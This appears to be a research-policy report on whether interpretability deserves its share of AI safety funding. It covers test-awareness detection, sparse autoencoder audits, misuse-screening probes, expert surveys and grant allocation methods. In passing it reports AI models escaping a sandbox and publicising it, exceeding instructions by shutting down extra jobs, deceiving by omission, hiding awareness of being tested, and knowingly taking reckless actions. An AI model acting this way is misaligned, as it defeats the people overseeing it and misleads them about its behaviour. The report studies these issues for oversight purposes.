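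White-box methods have the clearest advantage when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. In about 29% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test, according to *Overview*, hugobowne's summary of the model's system card. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 showed significant rates of test awareness and did not always put it into words. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. Someone who read only the model's answers could have seen that it mentioned tests much more often than earlier models did, but not how well it distinguished them from real use.

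Anthropic says that models' awareness of being tested has had only modest effects on their behaviour so far, but calls it a trend to watch closely. A review, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimated test awareness in that model, and that reading the model's chain of thought misses reasoning the model never writes down. If the review is right, developers should value white-box measurements more than they do.

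However, the remedies may not require interpretability. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi notes that this model voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent models did, and that Anthropic responded by relying on trials inside the company and on more realistic test environments. Both show how a model behaves when it has less reason to suspect a test.

### What a model knows when it misbehaves

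Anthropic also monitored Claude Opus 4.5's internal features to investigate isolated cases in which the model had deceived people by omission. In one group of cases, it left out concerning information about Anthropic. Interpretability could explain these omissions, but behavioural tests had already found them.

Mythos Preview's misbehaviour was also largely visible without access to its activations. One early version escaped from a restricted environment and then publicised what it had done on public websites. Another time, testers told the model to end one job and it shut down several. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that Anthropic's interpretability tools revealed features related to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. According to hugobowne, researchers also found that representations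 of positive emotions made the model act more impulsively. This effect would be hard to learn from its actions alone.

Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wants. Anthropic says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model knows these actions are transgressive while taking them. This could affect the choice of remedy, because clearer instructions may be enough for a model that has misunderstood a rule but would do little for one that understands the rule and breaks it anyway.

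Anthropic also monitored Mythos Preview's activations on a large scale in transcripts from reinforcement learning, which is early enough to influence training. The final version behaved recklessly much less often than earlier ones. But the developers had also seen the reckless actions directly, so they could have made the same improvements without the monitoring.

By Opus 4.6, Anthropic was trying out activation oracles, circuit tracing and SAE features as practical tools for investigating a model's behaviour, and it used similar white-box monitoring for Opus 4.7. The company says all its recent system cards include such evidence, but it does not appear to have said that any of it led to a delayed or cancelled release.

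### Do sparse autoencoders find a model's real features?

Much of this work relies on SAE features and the names people give them. A feature called "fake or suspicious content" is useful evidence only if it corresponds to something the model represents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from features they had chosen, so that they could test SAEs against a known answer. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four SAE designs on the result.

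They measured how well each SAE rebuilt the activations:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always outputs the mean scores 0. The researchers also checked how many of the true features each SAE had recovered. They counted a true feature as recovered if an SAE feature pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means an identical direction.

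In the more realistic version of the test, some features were much rarer than others. All four SAEs scored a respectable 0.71 for explained variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The design of the SAE matters a great deal. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the others recovered almost none.

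All four mainly recovered the most common features. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because a feature related to sabotage or deception might be active very rarely. However, the percentages may not apply to real models, because the artificial features occurred independently of one another and features in a real model are often related.

Korznikov and colleagues then tested SAEs on real activations, mainly from a small version of Gemma 2. They had no list of the model's true features, so they checked whether fully trained SAEs scored better than SAEs that had learned much less. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature contributes to the reconstruction. To limit what an SAE could learn, the researchers set either the encoder or the decoder at random and kept it fixed during training. In a less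 strict version, the decoder's directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Predicting when a feature is active from a written description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with very few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

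Some features in the partly random SAEs had convincing descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness". These SAEs have tens of thousands of features, so some will match a recognisable concept by chance. A list of well-named features therefore gives a funder little evidence that an SAE reflects how a model works.

The gentler baseline is less random than it sounds. If a direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, training can still account for 36% of its squared length (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder or decoder completely, the SAEs scored only about 0.6 for reconstruction, so full training does help. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

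The results don't undo the finding about Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic's researchers steered the model with their chosen features and compared the effects with those of random features from the same SAEs. Four of the directions they used did not come from SAEs. The results do weaken any claim that rests mainly on a feature's name, and they are consistent with the SAEs' poor performance in AuditBench.

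### Probes that screen for misuse

Developers also use model internals to detect users who are trying to misuse a model. The usual baseline is a text classifier, a separate AI model that reads the conversation. Running a second model on every conversation takes a lot of computing. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers added about 23% to the computing needed to run the main model, which limited where the company could use them.

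A linear probe needs much less computation than a text classifier because the main model has already computed the activations the probe reads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on open models. A probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token (a short piece of text), while a 4-billion-parameter text classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

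Anthropic's researchers combined a probe with a text classifier. The probe checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to the classifier, and the final decision uses both scores. They tested this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and paid outside testers to attack it. The table compares it with three systems that use only text classifiers.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Real requests refused |
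|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last system costs about 40 times less to run than the single classifier for whole conversations, but probes account for only part of the saving. Most of the earlier reduction came from reserving the larger classifier for suspicious conversations and from using newer models and more efficient software. The fair comparison for probes is with the two text classifiers in the third row, which cost about eight times as much to run as the last system.

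In the system with two text classifiers, the small one read all the traffic and used about 77% of the compute. The larger one read roughly 10% of the traffic and used the other 23%. Using a probe for the first stage takes almost no compute, and the probe passes on only about 5.5% of the traffic. The new system therefore uses 23% × 5.5/10, or just under 13%, of the original compute, which is the eightfold saving.

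The evidence for better detection is weaker. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the system with a probe. They would have found one or two at the rate seen with the two text classifiers, so the difference could be chance. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, a probe alone almost matched the larger text classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes.

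Cunningham and colleagues show that probes can maintain roughly the same protection at much lower cost, though with a slightly higher refusal rate than the two text classifiers. They report the saving as a ratio, not in money. The system still relies on a text classifier to help judge suspicious conversations.

Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions about probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared these probes with Gemini models prompted to do the same job. It combined the different kinds of error into one score, where lower is better and a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

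| Method | Weighted error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% |
| The probe chosen for further experiments | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71% |
| Simple linear probe | 6.18% |

On these figures, the chosen probe performs slightly worse than Flash and Pro, although Kramár and colleagues say in places that their probes outperform language models. The probe costs over 10,000 times less to run. When the team used Flash for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, the combination had a lower error than either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide. Another combination, which used Flash for fewer cases, matched Flash's accuracy at about a fiftieth of the cost.

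The overall score also doesn't show how much the results differ between kinds of attack. On ordinary short requests for help with an attack, the chosen probe and Flash both missed 8.6%. The probe missed 42% of the attacks that an AI model had disguised as stories, twice Flash's rate, but only 2% of requests that used known jailbreaks, compared with 9% for Flash. A developer might reasonably choose either, depending on which attacks it expects.

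A simple linear probe, the cheapest kind, had worked almost perfectly in the team's earlier harmful-intent experiment but missed 99% of attacks buried in very long prompts. Training on long prompts would have helped but cost 22 times as much, so the researchers designed probes that handle long prompts after training only on short ones. None of their methods significantly reduced the success of attackers who keep adapting. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the misuse probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

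These savings come more from access to a model's internals than from understanding them. A company can train a probe, check its error rate and use it for years without learning what the probe has detected, and Marks would not count that as interpretability. But many of the researchers who developed Google's probes work on its interpretability team, so a funder could still credit the field with producing people who knew how to build them.

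| Study or use | Baseline | Added benefit | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's auditing game, 2025 | None for the same team without interpretability | Three of four teams found the hidden objective, some with help from interpretability | One model, four teams and no way to repeat the game |
| AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat, and black-box tools with a helper model | Up to about 7 percentage points over chat on the easiest group of models, but less than the best black-box tools | No test of white-box and strong black-box tools together |
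| Steering Sonnet 4.5 against test recognition, by Anthropic | 0% misaligned actions without steering | An estimate of up to 8–9% when the model is less aware of the test | The model already voiced its suspicion, and the test had only 100 prompts |
| Unspoken test awareness in later Claude models | Reading the model's answers | Evidence of suspicion that the model does not voice | Modest known effects on behaviour, and no release decision attributed to it |
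| Anthropic's misuse probes, by Cunningham and colleagues | Two text classifiers in sequence | About eight times less computing for similar protection | Still needs a text classifier, and refuses slightly more requests |
| Google DeepMind's misuse probes, by Kramár and colleagues | Prompted Gemini models | Over 10,000 times cheaper, with slightly more errors than Flash | Weak against some disguised attacks |
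| Tests of SAEs, by Korznikov and colleagues | Known artificial features, and partly random SAEs | Little or no gain over partly random SAEs on most standard measures | Small models, and baselines that still learn a good deal |

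## Does interpretability get too much of the safety budget, or too little?

Interpretability makes up roughly a fifth to just over a quarter of visible technical safety research, and public evidence can't show whether that share is too high or too low. The evidence gives more support for moving money within the field, from mapping models in full detail to testing and applying methods.

### Has a decade of work produced too little?

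Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make the bluntest case for spending less in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay on the website AI Frontiers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. He and Laura Hiscott call the returns on interpretability so far "roughly nonexistent". They want funders to scale the research down and safety strategists to assume that it will fail.

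They support this with a list of techniques that caused excitement and then disappointed. Feature visualisation, introduced in 2015, seemed to show that single neurons in image models responded to things such as whiskers, but many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated features. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, yet one kind barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task. When they slightly changed the task's format, those components accounted for less of the model's performance.

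The list is a good reason to distrust striking early results in this field, but it is a poorer guide to the total return because it contains only disappointments. For example, Hendrycks and Hiscott cite Google DeepMind's experiment on harmful prompts, in which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than "a simple baseline". That baseline was a linear probe, another white-box technique, and Anthropic has since used probes to make screening for misuse much cheaper.

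The field's methods have also changed. Many of the failures on the list began with an explanation that looked convincing, whereas Nanda now wants his team to test its work on tasks with measurable results. This should expose weak methods sooner, so the old failure rate may overstate how often new work will fail. But better testing doesn't guarantee better tools, and in AuditBench white-box tools still did worse than the best black-box ones.

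### Are large models too complex to explain?

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the disappointments were predictable. A large model has a huge number of weakly connected parts, and the whole behaves in ways that no part does alone. Scientists usually study such systems at a higher level. Meteorologists, for instance, forecast the weather without tracking every molecule in the atmosphere.

They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave things out. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up less than a kilobyte, a compression of at least a billion to one. If a description that short captured everything the model did, engineers could presumably have built a much simpler model. A short explanation will tend to omit the unusual cases where no simple rule works, which are often the dangerous ones.

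This is a strong argument against certifying a model as safe based on a short summary, but a partial understanding can still help. For example, one sentence is enough to say that a model suspects it is being tested, and Anthropic's researchers could steer against that suspicion without explaining the rest of the model.

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* also argues that any deception in real networks is probably much less well hidden than in the worst case, where nobody could distinguish it from harmless randomness. Real networks are trained, and training can learn only certain kinds of algorithm. This doesn't show that current methods can find the deception.

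Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models. They recommend representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped develop that studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. They report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. Like steering, it needs access to activations. A funder who took their advice could move money from circuits research to representation engineering without changing the total spent on white-box research.

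### Would other methods do the same jobs better?

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) went through 20 ways Nanda had suggested interpretability might reduce the risks from AI. He disagreed with most of them, often because he thought a more direct method existed. Whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, he wrote, "it is probably better to do it without it".

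Nanda suggested that interpretability could help people predict future systems. His example was induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. They appear suddenly during training, which suggests that models can gain abilities suddenly too. Segerie replied that interpretability explained this jump in ability but hadn't been needed to discover it, because researchers could already see it by testing how well the model copied random sequences.

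Segerie thought that detecting deception, the main motivation for much of the field, was out of reach. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had described eight levels of progress in interpretability, and only levels seven and eight offered much help against deception. Segerie put the field at level two. A dangerous model might also have no deceptive plan to find. A model that would seize power given the chance need not think about doing so until the chance arises, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle.

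Hubinger gave the best answer to Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* in the comments. He pointed out that Segerie had quoted his doubts about interpretability but not his view that other ways of dealing with deception are even harder. Segerie favoured reading a model's written reasoning, but Hubinger doubted that this would work, since a model need not write its deception down legibly. In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, which supports Hubinger's doubt but doesn't show that interpretability would do better.

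Richard Ngo objected that nobody can foresee what a breakthrough will be useful for, and he later made the same objection to Google DeepMind's approach. Segerie answered that this "proves too much", because it would justify almost any research. Segerie's answer is right as a guide to budgets. Basic science often does prove useful late, but funders still have to choose between interpretability and other research that might do the same, such as the mathematical theory of deep learning, which another commenter thought was a more direct route to the understanding Ngo wanted.

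Ngo did agree that interpretability probably attracted too many junior researchers, but he was less confident that it had too many senior ones. Segerie had reported that 14 of the 16 final projects on one 2023 training course were about interpretability, and that interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as others. The person who ran the course replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, for which interpretability was a good fit. Both of Segerie's figures count learners, so they are weak evidence about where money goes.

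Segerie later became more optimistic, mainly because of progress with SAEs and representation engineering, but he stood by his view of the community's priorities. Google DeepMind's team has since given SAEs lower priority, which removes some of the reason for his optimism.

### The case for spending more

Amodei wants interpretability research to speed up because he fears that AI's capabilities will outpace it. If he is right, a budget adequate for studying today's models will be too small for the models that matter most. But other safety methods may fall behind too, since more capable models may be better at fooling behavioural tests. His argument therefore supports more spending on safety in general, and it supports a larger share for interpretability only if extra money would help interpretability catch up more than it would help other methods.

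The possibility of deception is a more specific reason to fund interpretability, since a sufficiently capable model might deceive people without revealing it through its behaviour. A funder might therefore want a method that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, even if that method currently finds fewer problems than behavioural tests do. But white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, would have to keep working as models get better at concealment, and so far there is little evidence that they do.

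The third reason is cost, since universities can do much of the work without the largest models. With grants the size of Open Philanthropy's for David Bau's research, $10 million would support about 17 such groups for two years.

Low cost alone doesn't make the next interpretability grant worthwhile. The field may be less neglected than it looks, because ordinary research funders also pay for it. Findings from small models may not carry over to leading ones, and academics rarely have access to the internals of a commercial model before its release.

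### Nanda's portfolio

Neel Nanda accepted important points from both sides in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), which he wrote in a personal capacity. He didn't expect current research of any kind to produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems. Interpretability methods make errors, researchers have no correct answers to check the results against, and it is hard to prove that a model contains no deception. An intelligent enough system could also get around black-box methods.

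Nanda thinks people often notice the flaws in black-box methods and treat interpretability as the one reliable alternative, without holding it to the same standard. He would use it as one layer of defence among several. He told 80,000 Hours that he did not want people to conclude that they should "massively scale down" investment in the field. He leads an interpretability team, so he has an interest in keeping the field funded, but he also gave up its most ambitious claim about deception.

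A portfolio can justify paying for a method that performs poorly on its own. If two methods make mistakes independently:

share of deceptive models missed by both = (share missed by black-box methods) × (share missed by white-box methods)

Suppose black-box methods miss 20% of deceptive models and white-box methods miss 60%. If their failures are independent, together they miss 12%. Halving either method's failure rate would reduce this to 6%. A funder should therefore improve the method whose failure rate would cost less to halve, even if it is the worse method.

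The result depends heavily on whether the two methods' failures are independent. If white-box methods catch only models that black-box methods also catch, the combination still misses 20%, and a better white-box method may add nothing. If a new model can evade every black-box test, the combination misses 60%, and only better white-box methods would help. People who want more money for interpretability mostly worry about the second case.

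In a comment on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a researcher who studies how to use untrusted models safely named two problems that even a good detector of deception would leave unsolved. First, a developer might need to convince other people that a model is deceptive, and the researcher was sceptical that evidence from inside the model would persuade them. That scepticism conflicts with Amodei's hope that interpretability will supply the "smoking gun". Second, a developer might need to use a model safely after learning that it was scheming, and interpretability doesn't obviously help with that.

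### How specialists rank the options

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists which areas of AI safety and security research deserved more money. They carried out the survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy between December 2024 and March 2025. Of the 515 researchers they invited, 53 rated at least one of 105 areas. Each respondent chose the fields they knew and said how far they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 to 5:

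- **Importance:** Solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- **Tractability:** An extra $10 million or so over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. They ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each question. The table lists the areas closest to interpretability.

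| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 12 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
| Changing early training to make models more interpretable | 27 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 15.20 |
| Finding out what a model knows but does not say | 39 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 |
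| How a model's internals develop during training | 50 | 3.75 | 3.29 | 12.32 |
| Interpretability foundations, such as how models represent concepts | 55 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 11.57 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 |

Evaluations and monitoring scored higher than any of these. Tests for deception and similar behaviour came third, with 20.19, and monitoring AI agents came fourth, with 19.70. Within interpretability, respondents rated checking whether methods work above the feature and circuit analysis that Hendrycks and Hiscott want to scale down. These respondents had chosen interpretability as a field they knew, so outsiders' prejudice is unlikely to explain the low rating.

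Feature and circuit analysis divided raters more than almost any other area. The published mean and variance show that four or five of its seven raters agreed that solving its problems would greatly reduce the risk, two or three disagreed, and none was neutral. Of the eight raters for validating and applying methods, seven agreed with that statement about their area and one was neutral.

With so few raters, the exact ranks mean little. The two areas' importance ratings differ by 0.95 points, with a standard error of about 0.7 if the two sets of ratings are treated as independent, so the gap could easily be chance. Comparisons between fields are even less reliable, because different people rated interpretability and evaluations, and one group may have been more generous. Multiplying the ratings also treats "strongly agree" as five times "strongly disagree", but nobody told the respondents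 that the scale worked this way.

The tractability question asks about a marginal return, which is rare. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that its two-year limit puts basic science at a disadvantage. They suggest that research on how models reason, and on information that models contain but do not output, probably needs larger programmes lasting several years. A low tractability score at $10 million can therefore be a reason to spend either more or nothing. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* describes a similar pattern in its field: the most cost-effective priorities are shared tools and procedures, but the most important ones tend to need action on a larger scale.

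### How both sides can be right

Hendrycks and Hiscott mostly judge the average return on past work, while a funder has to decide where to spend the next dollar. Suppose the field has spent $90 million on detailed model maps that nobody uses and $10 million on probes that saved $30 million. The average return is 30 cents per dollar, so the field looks like a bad investment. But the probes returned $3 per dollar, so cutting both kinds of work equally would be a mistake.

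A foundation's next dollar may be better spent on research that checks whether interpretability methods can be trusted than on probes. Developers already have a commercial reason to fund probes, because probes save them computing costs. Research that checks the methods helps everyone, but a company gains less from showing that its own methods are unreliable. The survey's respondents also thought an extra $10 million would make a real difference to this research.

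### Disagreements about facts and about time

Experiments could settle some of this dispute. Researchers can test whether white-box methods catch deception that black-box methods miss, whether results from small models hold for large ones, and whether a partial explanation still works in unusual cases. The answers would apply only to the models tested, but they would narrow the disagreement over Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from complexity and over the size of Nanda's portfolio effect.

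Other disagreements would remain because they concern how much time is left. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider more than a decade without a lasting success long enough to judge the field, while Amodei saw the years of work still needed as a reason to hurry. Segerie wanted more effort on governance partly because he thought disasters from misuse or gross negligence could come soon, and said he would be happy to reinvest in alignment once people could prevent them.

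Suppose everyone agreed that circuit analysis would start to produce useful results in 15 years. A funder who expected dangerous AI in three years would stop funding it, while one who expected dangerous AI in 25 years would have good reason to continue. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* considers a more cautious position, that for now it is more cost-effective to gather evidence by building and testing models than to stop and develop deeper theories. The paper accepts that this may be reasonable, but adds that anyone who holds this position should hope others are willing to go against it.

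## Do explicit payoff metrics decide any of these budgets?

No funder or AI developer appears to have publicly documented using a formula to set interpretability's share of a safety budget. A search found no example in the calls for proposals, selection criteria and grant announcements of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Schmidt Sciences, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK's AI Security Institute. There was also none in public accounts of the DARPA and IARPA programmes, or in what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published about their priorities. Any of these organisations could have a private formula.

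The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closest. It uses an algorithm to divide money between organisations, though not between research areas.

People can use a metric to compare methods, to judge a project they have paid for, or to divide a budget between research areas. Interpretability researchers have many metrics for comparing methods, but these are a poor guide to budgets, because a benchmark can show that one sparse autoencoder (SAE) is better than another without showing that anyone needs either.

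### Benchmarks for comparing methods

*SAEBench* (2025) is the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The tests measure an SAE's quality indirectly because a model's true features are unknown. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of these tests.

He first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, so any spread in the scores was noise. From that spread he calculated how large the gap between two SAEs' scores must be for one run of each to reliably tell them apart.

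| Test | What it scores | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well a single SAE feature can classify text, for example by language or profession | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes | The same, with 113 datasets instead of 5 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | How well an AI model can predict when a feature is active from a written description of it | 0.839 | 0.016 |
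| RAVEL (disentanglement score) | Whether changing features can alter a fact about one thing without affecting related things | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | How much of a classifier's deliberate bias disappears when researchers switch off the features linked to it | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | Whether switching off the features for one category damages the classifier for that category more than the others | 0.094 | 0.083 |

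For targeted probe perturbation, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself.

Chanin also scored SAEs at intervals during training. When he switched off 500 features, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. He then tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. When he switched off many features, SAEs that had recovered the true features more accurately tended to score worse on spurious correlation removal. He concluded that researchers should not use either test to evaluate SAEs.

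The failure of the spurious correlation removal test is awkward because the test is close to a practical use. Its designers adapted it from the method that Marks and his colleagues used to stop a classifier from relying on gender. That method may still work, but a high score on the test is poor evidence that an SAE would work well in it.

The other tests do not reliably detect the small differences that researchers usually care about. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, each from three random starting points. On several tests, including the one-feature version of sparse probing, a different variant scored best for each starting point. If a researcher trained each variant only once, the top score could easily be due to chance. The sae-probes test was the most reliable, which Chanin attributes partly to its much larger number of datasets, but even it could not reliably separate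 variants of the same design.

Even a perfectly reliable score could be a poor measure of usefulness for safety. These tests mostly compare SAEs with one another, so the top-scoring SAE might still do worse than an ordinary linear probe, as SAEs did in Google DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment. They also use concepts that people can easily label, such as professions, whereas a developer worried about sabotage needs features for something rare that it may not know how to describe. SAEBench includes a test of unlearning, which is closer to a safety task, but Chanin left it out of his audit because it requires chat models.

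The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) covers more kinds of method, in two tracks. In one, researchers try to find the circuit that a model uses for a task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, explains the scoring. The organisers measure how faithfully circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour, plot faithfulness against size, and take the area under the curve. A method scores well if even its small circuits are faithful.

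In the other track, researchers try to find where a model represents a particular variable in its computation. The organisers change the variable there and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected, which is a stricter test than finding a correlation. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found in *MIB* that a supervised method did best, while SAE features were no better than the model's ordinary neurons. The neuron baseline made the benchmark much more informative, because without it the results would only have shown SAEs coming second to a method that needs labels.

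Methods improved during the competition. Combining several circuit-finding methods helped, as did filtering out components whose effects were unstable. In the variable-finding track, more flexible, non-linear methods improved results substantially. Mueller and colleagues say the benchmark makes them more confident that the field has made real progress, and these results support that view.

However, in both tracks someone has already chosen what to look for. An auditor examining a new model has to discover what is wrong with it before explaining the mechanism. A method could find the circuit for a chosen task perfectly and still not help find a hidden objective. Open Philanthropy's rule about black-box baselines and Google DeepMind's proxy tasks come closer to testing usefulness, but they too compare methods on a task chosen in advance.

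### Metrics for judging a funded project

A funder can judge a project by whether the researchers did what they promised or by how well the result works. The AI Security Institute uses milestones mostly for the first purpose, and IARPA used scored rounds in its TrojAI programme for the second. Anthropic set a numerical test for its automated jailbreak finder but no threshold for what interpretability should add to its alignment assessments.

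Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* describes a more promising kind of record, in which grant investigators forecast the odds of success and track those forecasts over time. The funder also does not support projects when it is unsure what success would look like.

Forecasts are useful because staff can compare them across very different projects. Suppose staff gave a group of interpretability grants an average 30% chance of success, and gave a group of evaluation grants the same average. If 10% of the interpretability grants and 30% of the evaluation grants succeeded, staff would have reason to think that they overrate interpretability proposals. *Hits-Based Giving* does not include any forecast results, so outsiders can't use it to make this comparison.

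Even a good record of successes would describe the average return on past grants, not what the next one would achieve.

### Metrics for dividing a budget

Funders have only rough tools for choosing between research areas. The importance, neglectedness and tractability test can produce a number, but the inputs are mostly judgements. O'Brien and colleagues turned specialists' ratings into a ranking of research areas, though no funder appears to have said it used the ranking to set a budget. Open Philanthropy's stars marked its favourite areas but did not show how much better it thought they were than the others.

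Coefficient Giving also has a "bar for impact", which it defines as the minimum expected return that justifies a grant. This may be what a member of its staff meant by the "ROI bar". In principle, a funder could divide its whole budget by supporting every project above such a bar. Each area's share would then be the total awarded to its successful applications.

This works only if staff can estimate returns in the same units for interpretability, evaluations and everything else. Coefficient Giving says it can't calculate expected value precisely, and often approximates it by considering how much good a project would do if it fully succeeded and how much harm it could do if it were badly misguided. This approximation may favor interpretability, because a reliable detector of deception would be enormously valuable even if the chance of building one is tiny.

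### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It uses what it calls the S-process (short for "Simulation"). Evaluators called recommenders read the applications and estimate how much good each organisation would do with different amounts of money. Software then works out where the money should go.

The recommenders draw curves showing the marginal value of funding each applicant. In an earlier round, which allocated $9.6 million, each recommender set the value of an applicant's first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between. The software then simulated the recommenders taking turns, each assigning $1,000 to the applicant with the highest marginal value on that recommender's curves. Recommenders could also hold money back for a later round.

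As an invented example, suppose that one recommender has $800,000 to divide between two organisations. The first dollar to organisation A is worth 10 units, and the value falls steadily to zero at $1 million. The first dollar to organisation B is worth 6 units, and the value falls to zero at $600,000:

value of A's next dollar = 10 × (1 − A's funding ÷ $1,000,000)

value of B's next dollar = 6 × (1 − B's funding ÷ $600,000)

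A receives the first $400,000, which brings the value of its next dollar down to 6 units. The two organisations split the remaining $400,000 equally, so A ends up with $600,000 and B with $200,000. Another dollar would then be worth 4 units at either. According to these curves, no other division of the $800,000 would do more good.

The result depends heavily on how much each organisation says it can use. If A persuaded the recommender that it could use $2 million, and the value of its first dollar stayed the same, its curve would fall half as fast and it would receive the entire $800,000. A recommender in the earlier round warned that applicants could benefit from this by asking for a lot. Recommenders could compensate by changing a curve's shape, but he thought they had not come close to doing so fully.

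This is a marginal calculation, but its inputs are the recommenders' judgements. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the process favours grants that at least one recommender is excited about, rather than aiming for consensus. Tallinn decides how much influence each recommender has, and he can adjust the final amounts and make grants that the process did not recommend.

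S-process recommenders draw a curve for each organisation, not for interpretability as a whole. A recommender who thinks the field has too much money can give lower values to every interpretability group, but readers can't tell from the published results whether low values reflect that opinion or a low opinion of the groups themselves.

Interpretability's share therefore has to be added up afterwards from individual grants. In 2024, the process recommended $343,000 for Timaeus, $133,000 for Decode Research, where Chanin works, and $74,000 for Simplex, together 2.9% of the $19.01 million recommended. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), Timaeus received $276,000 the following year, or 0.8% of a much larger round, and the other two are not listed. They may not have applied, so the fall is weak evidence that recommenders thought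 less of interpretability. Other recipients may also do some interpretability research.

The fund sets rough budgets in advance for some themes, but it did not stick to them in 2025. It expected the recommenders for its Freedom Track, which is about preventing concentrations of power, to direct $2–4 million, but they directed $13.99 million. It expected the same range from the Fairness Track's recommenders, who directed $1.8 million. The fund says that recommenders often supported applications from outside their own track.

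For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund again estimated how much it would give through each track before comparing applications. It estimated $10–20 million for the Main Track and $2–4 million each for freedom, fairness, climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. None of these tracks is dedicated to interpretability or any other AI safety method.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives the fund's simulated allocations of another $5 million or $15 million. Timaeus would receive $100,000 (2%) of the $5 million or $450,000 (3%) of the $15 million, compared with 0.8% of the original round.

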